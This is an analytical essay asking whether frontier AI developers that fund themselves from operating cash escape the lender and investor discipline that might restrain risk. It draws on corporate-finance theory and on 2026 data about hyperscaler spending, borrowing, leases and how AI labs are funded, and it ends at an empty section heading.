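# Does self-funded frontier AI development escape the market discipline that might restrain risk?

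## The argument and the terms it depends on

Frontier AI development means building and training the most capable general-purpose AI models, and building the data centres that house the chips they run on. Large technology companies at first paid for much of it from their other businesses' earnings. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, describes how the leading firms long covered their investments from operating cash and have lately turned to borrowing. A company that spends its own money does not have to persuade a bank, a bond fund or a new shareholder that its plans are sensible. If those financiers would have insisted on caution, paying from profits removed a restraint, and the public may be less safe as a result.

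*Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the three months to June 2026 the company took in $90 billion and put $41 billion into capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. That October, *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders, with Microsoft among the more comfortable. To the extent that Microsoft pays for a data centre out of its own cash, it makes the decision internally. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, explains the spending to shareholders on a quarterly call. Shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares, but Microsoft can build the data centre without new money from them.

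Applied Digital, a Dallas company that builds and operates data centres, had to ask investors for the money to pay for 200 megawatts of computing capacity in Harwood, North Dakota. In March 2026 one of its subsidiaries offered them $2.15 billion of bonds at 6.75% interest, or about $145 million a year, and buyers paid 98 cents for each dollar of debt. The terms that Applied Digital (2026) announced also gave bondholders first claim on substantially all of the subsidiary's assets and set up a reserve account for debt payments. The parent company promised to contribute whatever money was needed to finish on time. Investors who thought the plan reckless could decline to buy, and if enough had declined, the project would have failed or its terms would have changed.

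### Where a firm's money comes from

Retained earnings are profits that a firm keeps instead of paying out to its shareholders. Self-funding means paying for investment from operating cash and savings, without new borrowing or new shares. The free cash flow that companies report is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. In *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen used the same term for cash beyond what a firm can profitably invest, an amount that company accounts don't show. He argued that debt limits the waste of this cash.

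A firm without enough cash can raise debt or equity. Debt is a promise to repay a fixed sum with interest, however the project turns out. Equity is a share of the firm's ownership, which entitles the holder to part of what remains after the firm has paid its debts. Selling new shares reduces the existing owners' stake, and Aldasoro and colleagues judge it a slow and costly way to fund AI projects while share prices are so volatile. Debt is therefore the usual alternative to a firm's own cash.

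Lenders protect themselves through contract terms and price. A covenant is a promise in a loan or bond contract, such as a promise to take on no further debt, that gives the lender rights if the borrower breaks it. The credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a government bond of the same length, and it widens when lenders think repayment is less certain. Lenders also compare risky borrowers with one another. According to 赵's report *AI算力融资正被重新定价*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, an affiliate of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital sold $1.1 billion of bonds for a Virginia data centre at a yield of 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points above the average for bonds with the same credit rating. CoreWeave, a computing-rental company with a low credit rating, had taken all of the capacity for fifteen years, and the rating agency S&P named the dependence on this single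 customer as a key risk.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. If the company owes more than it owns, the shortfall falls on its lenders and on anyone it has injured and cannot compensate. Shareholders can therefore benefit from gambles that are bad overall. Suppose a firm has assets worth 100 and debts of 80, which leaves the shareholders a stake of 20. A gamble has even odds of turning the assets into 160 or 20. It destroys value, because the assets would be worth 90 on average. But the shareholders get 80 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 40, which is double their original stake. The lenders get 80 or 20, an average of 50, instead of a certain 80. Economists call this risk-shifting, because shareholders take the gains while lenders or outsiders bear part of the losses. Lenders include covenants in loan agreements partly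 to prevent it.

### Monitoring and influence

Market discipline is the pressure that lenders and shareholders put on a firm's conduct. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, divide it into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors correctly understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly incorporate them into its share and bond prices. Influence means that managers respond to a price change by acting to correct the underlying problem. Discipline requires both, but it is easy to find evidence of monitoring and assume that influence follows.

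Investors may charge a bank more for taking risks without changing how its managers behave. Gendreau and Humphrey found in 1980 that banks with more borrowed money relative to their own capital had to pay more for both debt and equity, as Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2014) recount in *Do Stock Markets Discipline US Bank Holding Companies*. But Gendreau and Humphrey found no evidence that the higher cost led managers to change their borrowing relative to other banks.

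Bliss and Flannery tested whether investors influenced managers at 107 American bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks) between 1986 and 1997. They first checked whether a fall in the price of a company's shares or bonds predicted a later change in something managers control, such as dividends or the number of employees. They then checked whether investors welcomed the change, by seeing if the price rose when managers did more of it than expected. Beneficial influence required both, and they found very little sign of it in their regressions. In the journal version, Bliss and Flannery (2002) concluded that day-to-day influence remained "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence".

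The test cannot detect restraint when a manager never proposes a risky investment, knowing that bondholders would object and borrowing would become more expensive. The paper acknowledges this limitation and therefore treats its result as a lower bound. The same difficulty arises with AI companies, since nobody outside the firm sees a project that an executive dropped before it reached the board.

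Nobody doubts that investors can force a firm to act in an emergency. When lenders in the money market refused to renew Penn Central's short-term borrowing, the American railway company had to file for bankruptcy. Short of an emergency, extreme market signals may influence firms where ordinary ones fail. Baele and colleagues studied 899 bank holding companies from 1991 to 2007 and looked only at the most extreme tenth of stock-market signals. Banks whose share prices were unusually volatile for their type went on to raise their target capital buffers and reduce their liquidity risk, the danger of running short of cash. This is better evidence of influence than earlier work had produced, but it concerns banks, which also answer to government supervisors.

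Investors' influence can also increase risk. Bondholders mainly want to avoid default, since they gain little if the company does very well. Shareholders may prefer a riskier strategy if its expected return is high enough. In Bliss and Flannery's sample, a company's shares and bonds moved in the same direction in only 55% of quarters, after adjustment for wider market movements. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016), using data from 2007 and 2013, found that market discipline rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest American financial institutions. Saying that a company faces market discipline therefore doesn't specify which investors are influencing it or what they want it to do.

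### Three kinds of risk

"Risk" in this debate can mean at least three things. The first is investor loss, the chance that those who financed a firm do not get their money back. S&P's worry about the Virginia data centre is an example. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent, the project would lose its income, and a building designed for AI computing might be hard to let to anyone else.

Wider financial instability begins when investors' losses spread to others. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, an article in the Bank for International Settlements' *Quarterly Review*, describes "shadow borrowing" by the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre builders (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). These arrangements work much like debt but stay largely off the companies' balance sheets. They tie the hyperscalers to insurers and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies),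 while banks back the borrowing vehicles with lines of credit. A failure in one place could therefore strain lenders elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bank is also concerned that borrowers in poorly disclosed deals may pledge the same asset more than once. The damage can reach people who never bought technology shares. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended.

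Third-party harm is damage to people who do not own, finance or trade with the firm. The term is most useful for harm that a firm's products or conduct cause directly, although a recession also hurts such people. Examples in AI include criminals using a model to break into a hospital's computers and, at the extreme, catastrophes such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of human control over very capable systems.

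These risks need not rise and fall together. An empty data centre can ruin its bondholders without hurting anyone else, and a developer whose model sells well can repay every lender on time even if the model helps somebody do great damage. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Bliss and Flannery mention in passing that externalities can undermine financial market discipline, but their study concerns the condition of the firm. Evidence that investors watch a firm's condition closely is evidence about investor loss, and applying it to public safety requires a further argument.

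### The four premises

The claim that self-funding makes frontier AI more dangerous rests on four premises.

1. Firms pay for frontier AI mainly from their own cash.
2. Firms that do so need not satisfy lenders or new shareholders.
3. Firms that must satisfy lenders or new shareholders invest less, or invest more carefully.
4. That care extends to third-party harm.

If all four claims hold, self-funded development escapes a discipline that would have made it safer for outsiders. The first two claims imply that the discipline is missing, and the last two imply that it would have improved outsiders' safety.

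Whether premise 1 is true depends on the date and the firm. It could be true of a hyperscaler in one year and false three years later, and it could be false throughout that period for a young AI developer that relies on outside investment. It also depends on what counts as a firm's own cash. A company may report little debt but still rely heavily on lenders if it rents a data centre from a separate entity that borrowed to build it.

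Premise 2 concerns raising new money. A company that doesn't need to sell bonds or shares still has existing shareholders, who can vote against directors or push the share price down by selling. The premise therefore holds only if these shareholders are weak, or at least weaker than the people a company must ask for funds.

Premise 3 contains two claims, one about investing less and one about investing more carefully. A firm could invest less by cancelling the least promising of ten data centres and building the other nine exactly as before, or invest more carefully by building all ten after scrutinising each one harder. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. The premise also requires influence, not just monitoring, because a lender who charges a higher rate and then watches the firm proceed unchanged has not made it invest differently.

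Premise 4 connects the argument's financial claims to public safety. A lender might closely examine a borrower's customers, construction schedule and electricity supply without asking what those customers' models can do.

If premise 1 is false, whatever discipline financiers supply is already in place, but that does not show that AI development is well controlled. A shift towards borrowing also gives a chance to observe how firms behave once they have lenders to satisfy.

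### Two routes from finance to safety

Financiers could make AI safer directly or indirectly. The direct way is to make safety a condition of funding. A lender has to learn about a danger to outsiders, care enough to act on it, and then either refuse to lend or write a condition into the contract and check that the borrower complies. For example, a bond's terms could bar the issuer from renting computers to any developer whose models had not passed an outside test of whether they help people make biological weapons.

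Loan conditions with the same legal form as a safety covenant, but a different purpose, are common. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that debt for a Norwegian project backed by Anthropic, the AI developer, came with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision. A credit rating measures how likely lenders are to be repaid. A safety covenant would instead tie the lender's rights to events such as a failed safety test or a serious accident.

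The indirect route does not depend on lenders caring about safety. When financing becomes scarcer or more expensive, firms build less or build later, and AI development slows or shrinks. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer bond investors large concessions to get its financing. Such terms can make the next project unprofitable.

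This route replaces premise 4 with the assumption that less or slower development means less harm. Delay might give researchers time to find better ways of controlling powerful models, but a company short of cash might equally cut its safety staff before its computing budget. A shortage of funding can also end quickly. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reported that Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% in June 2026 for a data centre serving CoreWeave, when the rate had been 10% the previous November. On a loan of that size, the lower rate saves about $48 million a year, and lenders can offer it without any change in how dangerous the models are.

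High borrowing costs also hurt borrowers with weak credit ratings most, while a company with as much cash as Microsoft can keep building and may gain ground on rivals that cannot. But cash doesn't fully protect a company when its suppliers depend on borrowing. CleanSpark was building for Meta, so a difficult bond market can delay computing capacity even for a company that could have paid for the building itself.

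## Who pays for frontier AI

Until about 2024, the hyperscalers paid for their data centres almost entirely from what their businesses earned. The financial-data company FactSet (2026) calculates that the debt the five companies added in their 2024 financial years equalled only 9% of their capital expenditure. In the twelve months to September 2024, Amazon had $47.7 billion of operating cash left after capital expenditure. In 2025, Meta still generated $115.8 billion from operations and spent $72.2 billion on capital expenditure. The remainder more than covered the $31.6 billion it paid shareholders in dividends and share buybacks.

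Spending has since grown much faster than income. The five companies' capital expenditure rose from $95 billion in their 2020 financial years to about $490 billion in the twelve months to May 2026, according to FactSet, and by mid-2026 new debt equalled 32% of capital expenditure. Processors and servers make up about 60% of the 2026 spending, up from about 43% in 2022. Companies expect them to last five or six years, far less than a building, so a growing share of the spending will recur.

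### When spending overtook cash

The research group Epoch AI used the five companies' filings to estimate when their combined capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow. It fitted a constant growth rate to each, using quarterly data from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and cash capital expenditure by about 70%, so spending as a share of operating cash grew by a factor of about 1.38 each year. At that pace, companies that spend 72% of their operating cash in one year will spend all of it in the next. If both trends continue, combined free cash flow will reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

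Epoch AI calls this a simple extrapolation, not a forecast. The date moves between the second and fourth quarters of 2026 depending on where the fit to operating cash flow begins. Adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. The calculation doesn't directly model how AI spending will affect future operating cash flow, which could grow faster if the new data centres earn well. It also leaves out new finance leases, which commit a company to years of payments for a building or equipment but involve little cash at signing.

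The results for the third quarter of 2026 fit the estimate. The table combines free cash flows from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese round-up of the earnings reports, with bond sales from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Matt Brill runs bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, and those portfolios may hold some of this debt.

| Company | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 | Bonds issued in 2026, to late November |
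|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | about $99 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | about $80 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $25 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | none |

Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in, although they define free cash flow slightly differently. Oracle uses a different fiscal calendar, and its spending already exceeded its operating cash flow when Epoch AI made its estimate.

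Alphabet still made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same three months. A profitable company can run short of cash while it is building quickly, because it pays for servers when it buys them but spreads their cost over several years when it calculates profit.

Alphabet and Meta reached this point sooner than Epoch AI projected from their individual trends, which was around the first quarter of 2027 for Alphabet and the third for Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, and Meta's turned negative the following quarter. Part of Alphabet's shortfall may have been temporary. It paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion, as 王 notes, and put $3.2 billion into inventory, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.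 Adding both sums back would still leave free cash flow at about −$0.6 billion. Over twelve months, Alphabet's free cash flow remained positive at $19.7 billion, down 73% from a year earlier.

Amazon's shortfall is harder to blame on one bad quarter because it covers a full year. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, against +$14.8 billion in the previous twelve. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. S&P gives a similar date for a return to positive free cash flow in a group that includes SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI.

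### Bonds and new shares

Alphabet has raised far more than it needed to cover its recent shortfalls. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, Rijo reports. The total was more than four times the quarter's cash deficit. Alphabet bought back no shares that quarter.

The stock came from a programme that Alphabet announced in June 2026 and priced at $84.75 billion, which FactSet calls the largest equity transaction by a listed company. Of that, $44.75 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, was for general corporate purposes such as AI spending. The other $40 billion mainly covers taxes due when employees receive shares, which Alphabet would otherwise have paid in cash. It therefore also helps to pay for data centres, by freeing up that cash.

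By June 2026, the five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion in debt and equity that year, more than twice their 2025 total, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Oracle depends most on outside funding. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the year to May 2026, and FactSet attributes its growing debt burden to contracts to build computing capacity for OpenAI. The other four have total debts of about one year's earnings or less, before interest, tax and depreciation.

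Microsoft sold no bonds, and its *FY27 Q1* earnings release reports that it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. However, its free cash flow makes its finances look somewhat stronger than they are. FactSet finds that Microsoft relies on finance leases more than the other hyperscalers do, and free cash flow largely excludes the cost of a new lease. Microsoft also spent less than it had planned that quarter, so some of the $18.6 billion is money it had expected to spend already. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Amy Hood attributed the lower spending to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

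### Leases and Meta's Hyperion

A company can also have someone else borrow. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes the usual arrangement, in which investors set up a separate legal entity to build and own a data centre. The entity raises debt privately, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a lease. Its rent repays the lenders, so the hyperscaler makes smaller payments over many years instead of a large one at the start.

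Meta used this structure for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital to develop the campus for about $27 billion, including the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The Blue Owl funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%.

Meta contributed land and the construction it had already begun. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling debt to the bond manager PIMCO and a few other investors. Meta agreed to manage the construction and then rent the whole campus.

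The first lease runs for only four years, after which Meta can extend it or leave. A short lease reduces the obligation Meta must record, but alone it would give little security to those lending for decades. Meta therefore added a guarantee covering the first sixteen years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed value, it may have to make up the difference, up to a cap. Lenders can rely on this guarantee as well as on the campus itself, while Meta avoids recording the project's debt as its own.

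Meta did not immediately need Blue Owl's money. In 2025 its operating cash exceeded its capital expenditure by about $44 billion, and Hyperion's construction costs would have been spread over several years. It could have bought back fewer shares and built the campus itself. Hyperion is therefore evidence that Meta chose outside finance before its free cash flow ran out. It also shows why reported free cash flow is a poor test of premise 1. Meta's 2025 accounts show that it covered its own investment, but bond investors were paying for one of its largest projects.

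FactSet puts the five companies' unrecorded lease commitments at about $820 billion. The newspaper Nikkei reached $1.65 trillion by also counting long-term contracts to buy chips and servers (Ma, 2026, *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*). Companies often disclose these sums in the notes to their accounts, so the usual label, "hidden debt", overstates the secrecy. In a quarterly filing, Alphabet alone listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

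A promise to buy chips in 2029 differs from a loan, because the company may be able to pay for them out of that year's earnings. A lease on a building that somebody else borrowed to construct is much closer to debt. Private credit funds supply some of the borrowed money. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion by January 2026.

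### The AI labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began without an established business that could pay for their research, and have had to persuade outsiders to invest, so Premise 1 has never applied to them. But some of those outsiders were cash-rich technology companies, so a hyperscaler's profits can fund a lab that does not belong to it.

OpenAI is the clearest case of dependence on such companies. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to it by 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a further $110 billion of investment, with Amazon pledging $50 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank pledging $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total, although most of Amazon's share depended on conditions that OpenAI had yet to meet.

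Anthropic's backers are more mixed. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024, to be paid in stages. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. The Singaporean state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, which included part of the Microsoft and Nvidia money. Anthropic has since published a prospectus for a public share sale.

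xAI announced a $20 billion round in January 2026, mostly from financial investors, with Nvidia and the network-equipment maker Cisco also taking part. SpaceX acquired it the following month. xAI can now draw on the income from rockets and satellite internet, but also on SpaceX's access to the stock market. Axios reported in June that SpaceX was expected to raise at least $85 billion by listing its shares.

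These announcements are not enough to calculate an exact share of each lab's funding. A pledge of "up to" $10 billion may never deliver the full amount in cash. Gains in the value of an investor's stake can also be mistaken for funding. Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Most of that reflects a higher valuation of what Amazon already held, and Anthropic did not receive it.

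When Amazon buys shares in OpenAI with its retail and cloud profits, the investment is an indirect form of self-funding, because OpenAI must convince Amazon's executives but those executives don't have to convince anyone else. This description fitted Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI well. It fits Amazon less well in 2026, because Amazon has sold $99 billion of bonds in a year and cannot separate the dollars that went to OpenAI from those that went to warehouses.

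Many of these investors also sell to the labs they fund, an arrangement known as circular financing. In the November 2025 agreement, for example, Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion between them in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Some of the invested money would return to the investors as sales. Unlike an ordinary shareholder or lender, an investor that also sells to a lab has a reason to want the lab to spend more.

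Herrera reports that Anthropic's prospectus commits it to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses it. That is about nine times the most that Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic in 2025, so Anthropic will have to get most of the money from customers or other investors.

Circular financing also makes it less clear what counts as a hyperscaler's own cash. Suppose OpenAI receives $1 billion from SoftBank and spends it on computing from Amazon. Amazon records the payment as revenue, and the money enters its operating cash flow. If Amazon then uses it to build a data centre, the project looks self-funded, although the money came from SoftBank. FactSet identifies the hyperscalers' dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as a concern, so the effect is probably not trivial, but the published accounts don't show its size.

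### What the borrowed money pays for

Money is fungible, so a bond's stated purpose doesn't show which activity depends on it. A company may sell a bond to build a data centre and spend its own cash on model research. If the bond sale had failed, it could have moved that cash to the data centre, postponed the building or cut something unrelated. To identify the activity that depends on the bond, one would need to know what the company would give up if it could not borrow.

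Research itself would probably be among the last things a hyperscaler cut. Operating cash flow is what remains after a company has paid its staff, so the figures above already account for the pay of Alphabet's AI researchers. Computing for research is the larger expense. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Alphabet's operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, so a $1 billion run would take about 0.6% of it.

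Developing a model costs more than a single training run, since a lab runs many experiments first. Josh You (2025), in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on work other than the final training of released models. Even $5 billion is less than 3% of Alphabet's operating cash flow in the recent twelve months.

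Buying the chips for a training run costs far more than the usual estimates of the run's cost, which count only the part of the chips' life that the run uses up. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's training at about $40 million on that basis, while the hardware cost about $800 million to acquire, twenty times as much. At the same ratio, a $1 billion run would need $20 billion of hardware, or 11% of Alphabet's yearly operating cash flow. If frontier runs now cost ten times the projection, the hardware would cost more than Alphabet's operations bring in over a year.

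Alphabet would not have to buy all the computing it needs for frontier models, because it spent about $160 billion on capital expenditure in those same twelve months and can move existing chips from customers to research. If lenders stopped lending, it could keep training frontier models for some time by renting less computing to others. It would scale back its next generation of data centres first. OpenAI and Anthropic are much less able to adjust this way, because they rent much of their computing from the companies that would be cutting back and have no older business to draw cash from.

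### Where premise 1 still holds

Taken literally, premise 1 holds even for Amazon, which still paid for AI "mainly" with its own money. Its operating cash covered about 80% of its capital expenditure in the twelve months to September 2026. But the argument about discipline depends on the remaining 20%, because Amazon could not have built as much without borrowing, selling assets or running down its savings. Amazon now depends on financiers for the last part of the money its plans require. Oracle depends on them more, and the labs depend on outsiders for a far larger share.

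Meta and Alphabet fall in between. Self-funding includes spending savings, and Meta held more than $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of $2.1 billion a quarter for years (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But Meta (2026) also reported $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, roughly as much as it had saved. Alphabet's cash from operations still covered its capital expenditure over the full twelve months, but not in either of the last two quarters, and it has sold bonds and shares to prepare for more spending.

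Microsoft is the only one of the five that still fits premise 1 fairly well. It pays for its purchases from operating cash and has money left for shareholders, although it also relies on leases and on data centres that other companies finance. Hood expects Microsoft's free cash flow to remain positive through the financial year ending in June 2027.

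## Why internal cash frees managers from outside scrutiny

A company that already has the money for a project does not need an outsider's approval to spend it. Companies commonly funded projects this way long before AI. Goshen's 1995 article *Shareholder Dividend Options* reports that American corporations paid for almost 75% of their new investment from internal cash between 1981 and 1991. Over the same years they bought back more shares than they sold. The economist William Baumol concluded in 1965 that many firms "manage to avoid the direct disciplining influences of the securities market".

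That is enough for Premise 2 to be true. Whether the freedom matters depends on how managers use it, and Jensen's 1986 article gives the best-known reason to expect they will use it badly.

### Why managers keep the cash

Shareholders want a company to take on a project only if it is worth more than it costs. Managers also gain from growth itself. They control more resources in a larger company, and Jensen cites evidence that executives' pay rises with sales. Middle managers also push for growth, because firms tend to reward them with promotions and a growing company has more senior posts to fill. Jensen also cites Gordon Donaldson, who studied twelve large American firms and concluded that their managers were maximising the cash and credit at their disposal rather than the value of the firm.

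Competition normally limits waste, because a firm with higher costs than its rivals may not survive. Jensen thought this pressure was weaker in new activities and in businesses that earn economic rents, meaning returns above what the same resources could earn elsewhere. Alphabet's search advertising plausibly earns such rents, and frontier AI is a new activity. Alphabet could therefore lose money on a poor AI project for years without endangering the company.

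When a company pays cash out to shareholders, its managers have less to spend and may have to ask investors to fund their next project. Those investors may look closely at the plan, charge a high price for their money or refuse. Managers who keep the cash avoid all three.

Owning shares gives a manager a reason not to waste the firm's cash. Hu, Yang and Zhu (2025) model a manager who can divert some of that cash for private benefit, which encourages investing too early. The manager also owns shares and so bears part of the cost, which encourages investing too late. A founder with a large stake may therefore waste less than a salaried executive would, but that stake can also carry enough votes to overrule everyone else.

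### Why a dividend is a weaker promise than a debt

Managers could reassure shareholders by promising a steady dividend, which can remove a lot of money from managers' control. *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* calculates that the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, instead of $160 billion, if they had never paid dividends. The paper notes that managers would have controlled the extra money without any additional monitoring.

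Directors can cut a dividend whenever they like. Share prices tend to fall sharply after a cut, which deters directors, but shareholders have little other recourse. Goshen found that no American court in the previous hundred years had ordered a management-controlled, publicly traded company to raise the dividend on its common stock. Investors can also remove managers through a hostile takeover, but a bidder for Microsoft or Alphabet would need trillions of dollars.

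Debt legally obliges a company to pay out cash. In Jensen's main example, a company borrows money to buy back shares, or gives shareholders bonds in exchange for their shares. It must then pay interest and principal out of its future earnings, and its creditors can take it to bankruptcy court if it does not. In the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, investors bought companies largely with borrowed money, and debts of ten times the equity were not uncommon. Managers with that much to repay had to cut projects they could otherwise have defended.

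Jensen argued that debt restrains managers only when the company issues it "without retention of the proceeds", meaning that the borrowed money goes to shareholders. AI companies borrow money to keep and invest in their own operations, so each bond sale gives their managers more to spend. Jensen wanted cash-rich companies to borrow and buy back shares, whereas in the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet borrowed, sold new shares and bought none back.

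Investors have reacted very differently to the two kinds of borrowing. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen collected studies of how share prices moved over the two days around an announcement. When companies exchanged debt for common stock, their shares gained an average of 21.9% after adjusting for market movements. When industrial companies sold ordinary debt for cash, the average change across 248 sales was −0.2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jensen accepted that taxes explained some of the gain, because companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits. He interpreted the near-zero result as new cash offset by an equally valuable promise to repay it. Whether shareholders gain then depends on what managers do with the money.

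Borrowing to invest restricts managers later, when the payments fall due, but only if the payments are large relative to the company's cash. At an assumed interest rate of 6%, Alphabet would pay $4.8 billion a year in interest on the roughly $80 billion of bonds it issued in 2026, which is less than 3% of its recent operating cash flow.

### Two meanings of free cash flow

A company can report negative free cash flow and still have had cash to waste, because the reported figure subtracts spending on bad projects as well as good ones. Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left after funding only the good projects, so a company has no spare cash if its free cash flow is negative in that sense.

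Suppose a company generates 180 from its operations and has good projects that cost 100. Its free cash flow in Jensen's sense is 80. If its managers spend 200 and borrow the extra 20, it will report free cash flow of −20. They have put the whole 80, plus the 20 they borrowed, into projects that are worth less to shareholders than they cost. A second company could report the same figures after spending 200 on good projects, and its free cash flow in Jensen's sense would be zero.

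An investor can't tell the two companies apart without knowing what their projects will earn, which for a data centre means forecasting several years of AI demand. The negative figures that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta reported in 2026 therefore do not show that their managers have run out of money to waste.

Jensen's longer paper also treats unused borrowing power as future free cash flow, because managers can draw on it at their discretion. By that measure, the managers of a profitable company with little debt can spend all its cash and still have considerable freedom.

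### A project worth 80 and a project worth 130

Suppose a firm holds 100 in cash and has no other assets. Its manager favours a project that costs 100 and will be worth 80 to shareholders. If the firm has no debt, the manager goes ahead, and the shareholders end up with 80 instead of 100.

Now suppose that the firm borrowed 100 last year, paid it to its shareholders and must repay its lenders today, without interest. The firm's cash goes to the lenders, so the manager can build the project only by raising another 100. Investors who understand the project will refuse, since they could get back at most 80. The shareholders still have the 100 they received last year, which leaves them 20 better off than if the manager had spent the firm's cash on the project.

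This result depends on Jensen's condition. If the firm had kept the borrowed 100, it would have 200 in cash today and could repay the lenders and still build the bad project with the rest.

If the project is instead worth 130, the manager of the debt-free firm builds it and the shareholders gain 30. The manager of the firm that owes its cash to lenders has to raise new money, but investors who can see what the project is worth will provide it. They need only 100 back, so that firm's shareholders also gain 30. As long as outsiders judge correctly, the debt blocks only the bad project.

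Outsiders may be unable to tell good projects from bad ones, since every manager will say their project is worth 130. If investors believe that three in ten such projects are worth 130 and the rest are worth 80, the average is 95. No terms would let investors recover the 100 they put in on average, so they refuse everyone, including the manager with the good project.

If lenders believe that half the projects are good, they value the average project at 105. They can then break even by asking for 120, because the good project will repay 120 and the bad one will repay the 80 it is worth. The good borrower pays 20 more than it would if lenders could recognise it. Both projects still get funded, so a higher interest rate can fail to impose any discipline.

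Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions*, showed that a firm can pass up a good project because its managers know something investors don't, even when there are no bad projects. In their example, a firm's existing assets are equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, and only its managers know which. The firm also has a project that costs 100 and would add a net 20 if the assets are worth 150, or 10 if they are worth 50. It has no cash, so it would have to raise the 100 by selling new shares.

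If investors expect the firm to sell shares in both cases, they will value the existing shares at 115, the average of 170 and 60. But suppose the assets are really worth 150. After the share sale, the firm would be worth 270, and the existing shareholders' portion would be worth about 144, less than the 150 they would have if the firm did nothing. Managers who act for those shareholders will drop the project, because selling underpriced shares costs more than the project earns. Investors can work this out, so they treat any share sale as a sign that the assets are worth only 50.

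The firm therefore misses a gain of 20 half the time, an average loss of 10. With 100 in the bank, it would invest in both cases. Without that cash, it would still sell shares at the low price in the first case if the project were good enough, for example if it added 100.

Managers cannot persuade investors just by saying that their prospects are excellent, because every firm would say the same. They would have to provide details that investors could check, but competitors could read those details too. An AI company seeking money for a new training method would face this problem acutely.

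Myers and Majluf used the model to explain why firms prefer to spend their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. Economists call this the pecking order. On this account, preferring internal cash can benefit shareholders because it keeps misinformed outsiders from blocking valuable projects. But Myers and Majluf assume that managers act for existing shareholders and that those shareholders do not trade in response to the firm's decisions. Jensen rejected the first assumption, arguing that managers often use financial flexibility for their own purposes, so beyond some point more flexibility makes the firm less valuable.

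### Why one round of scrutiny is not enough

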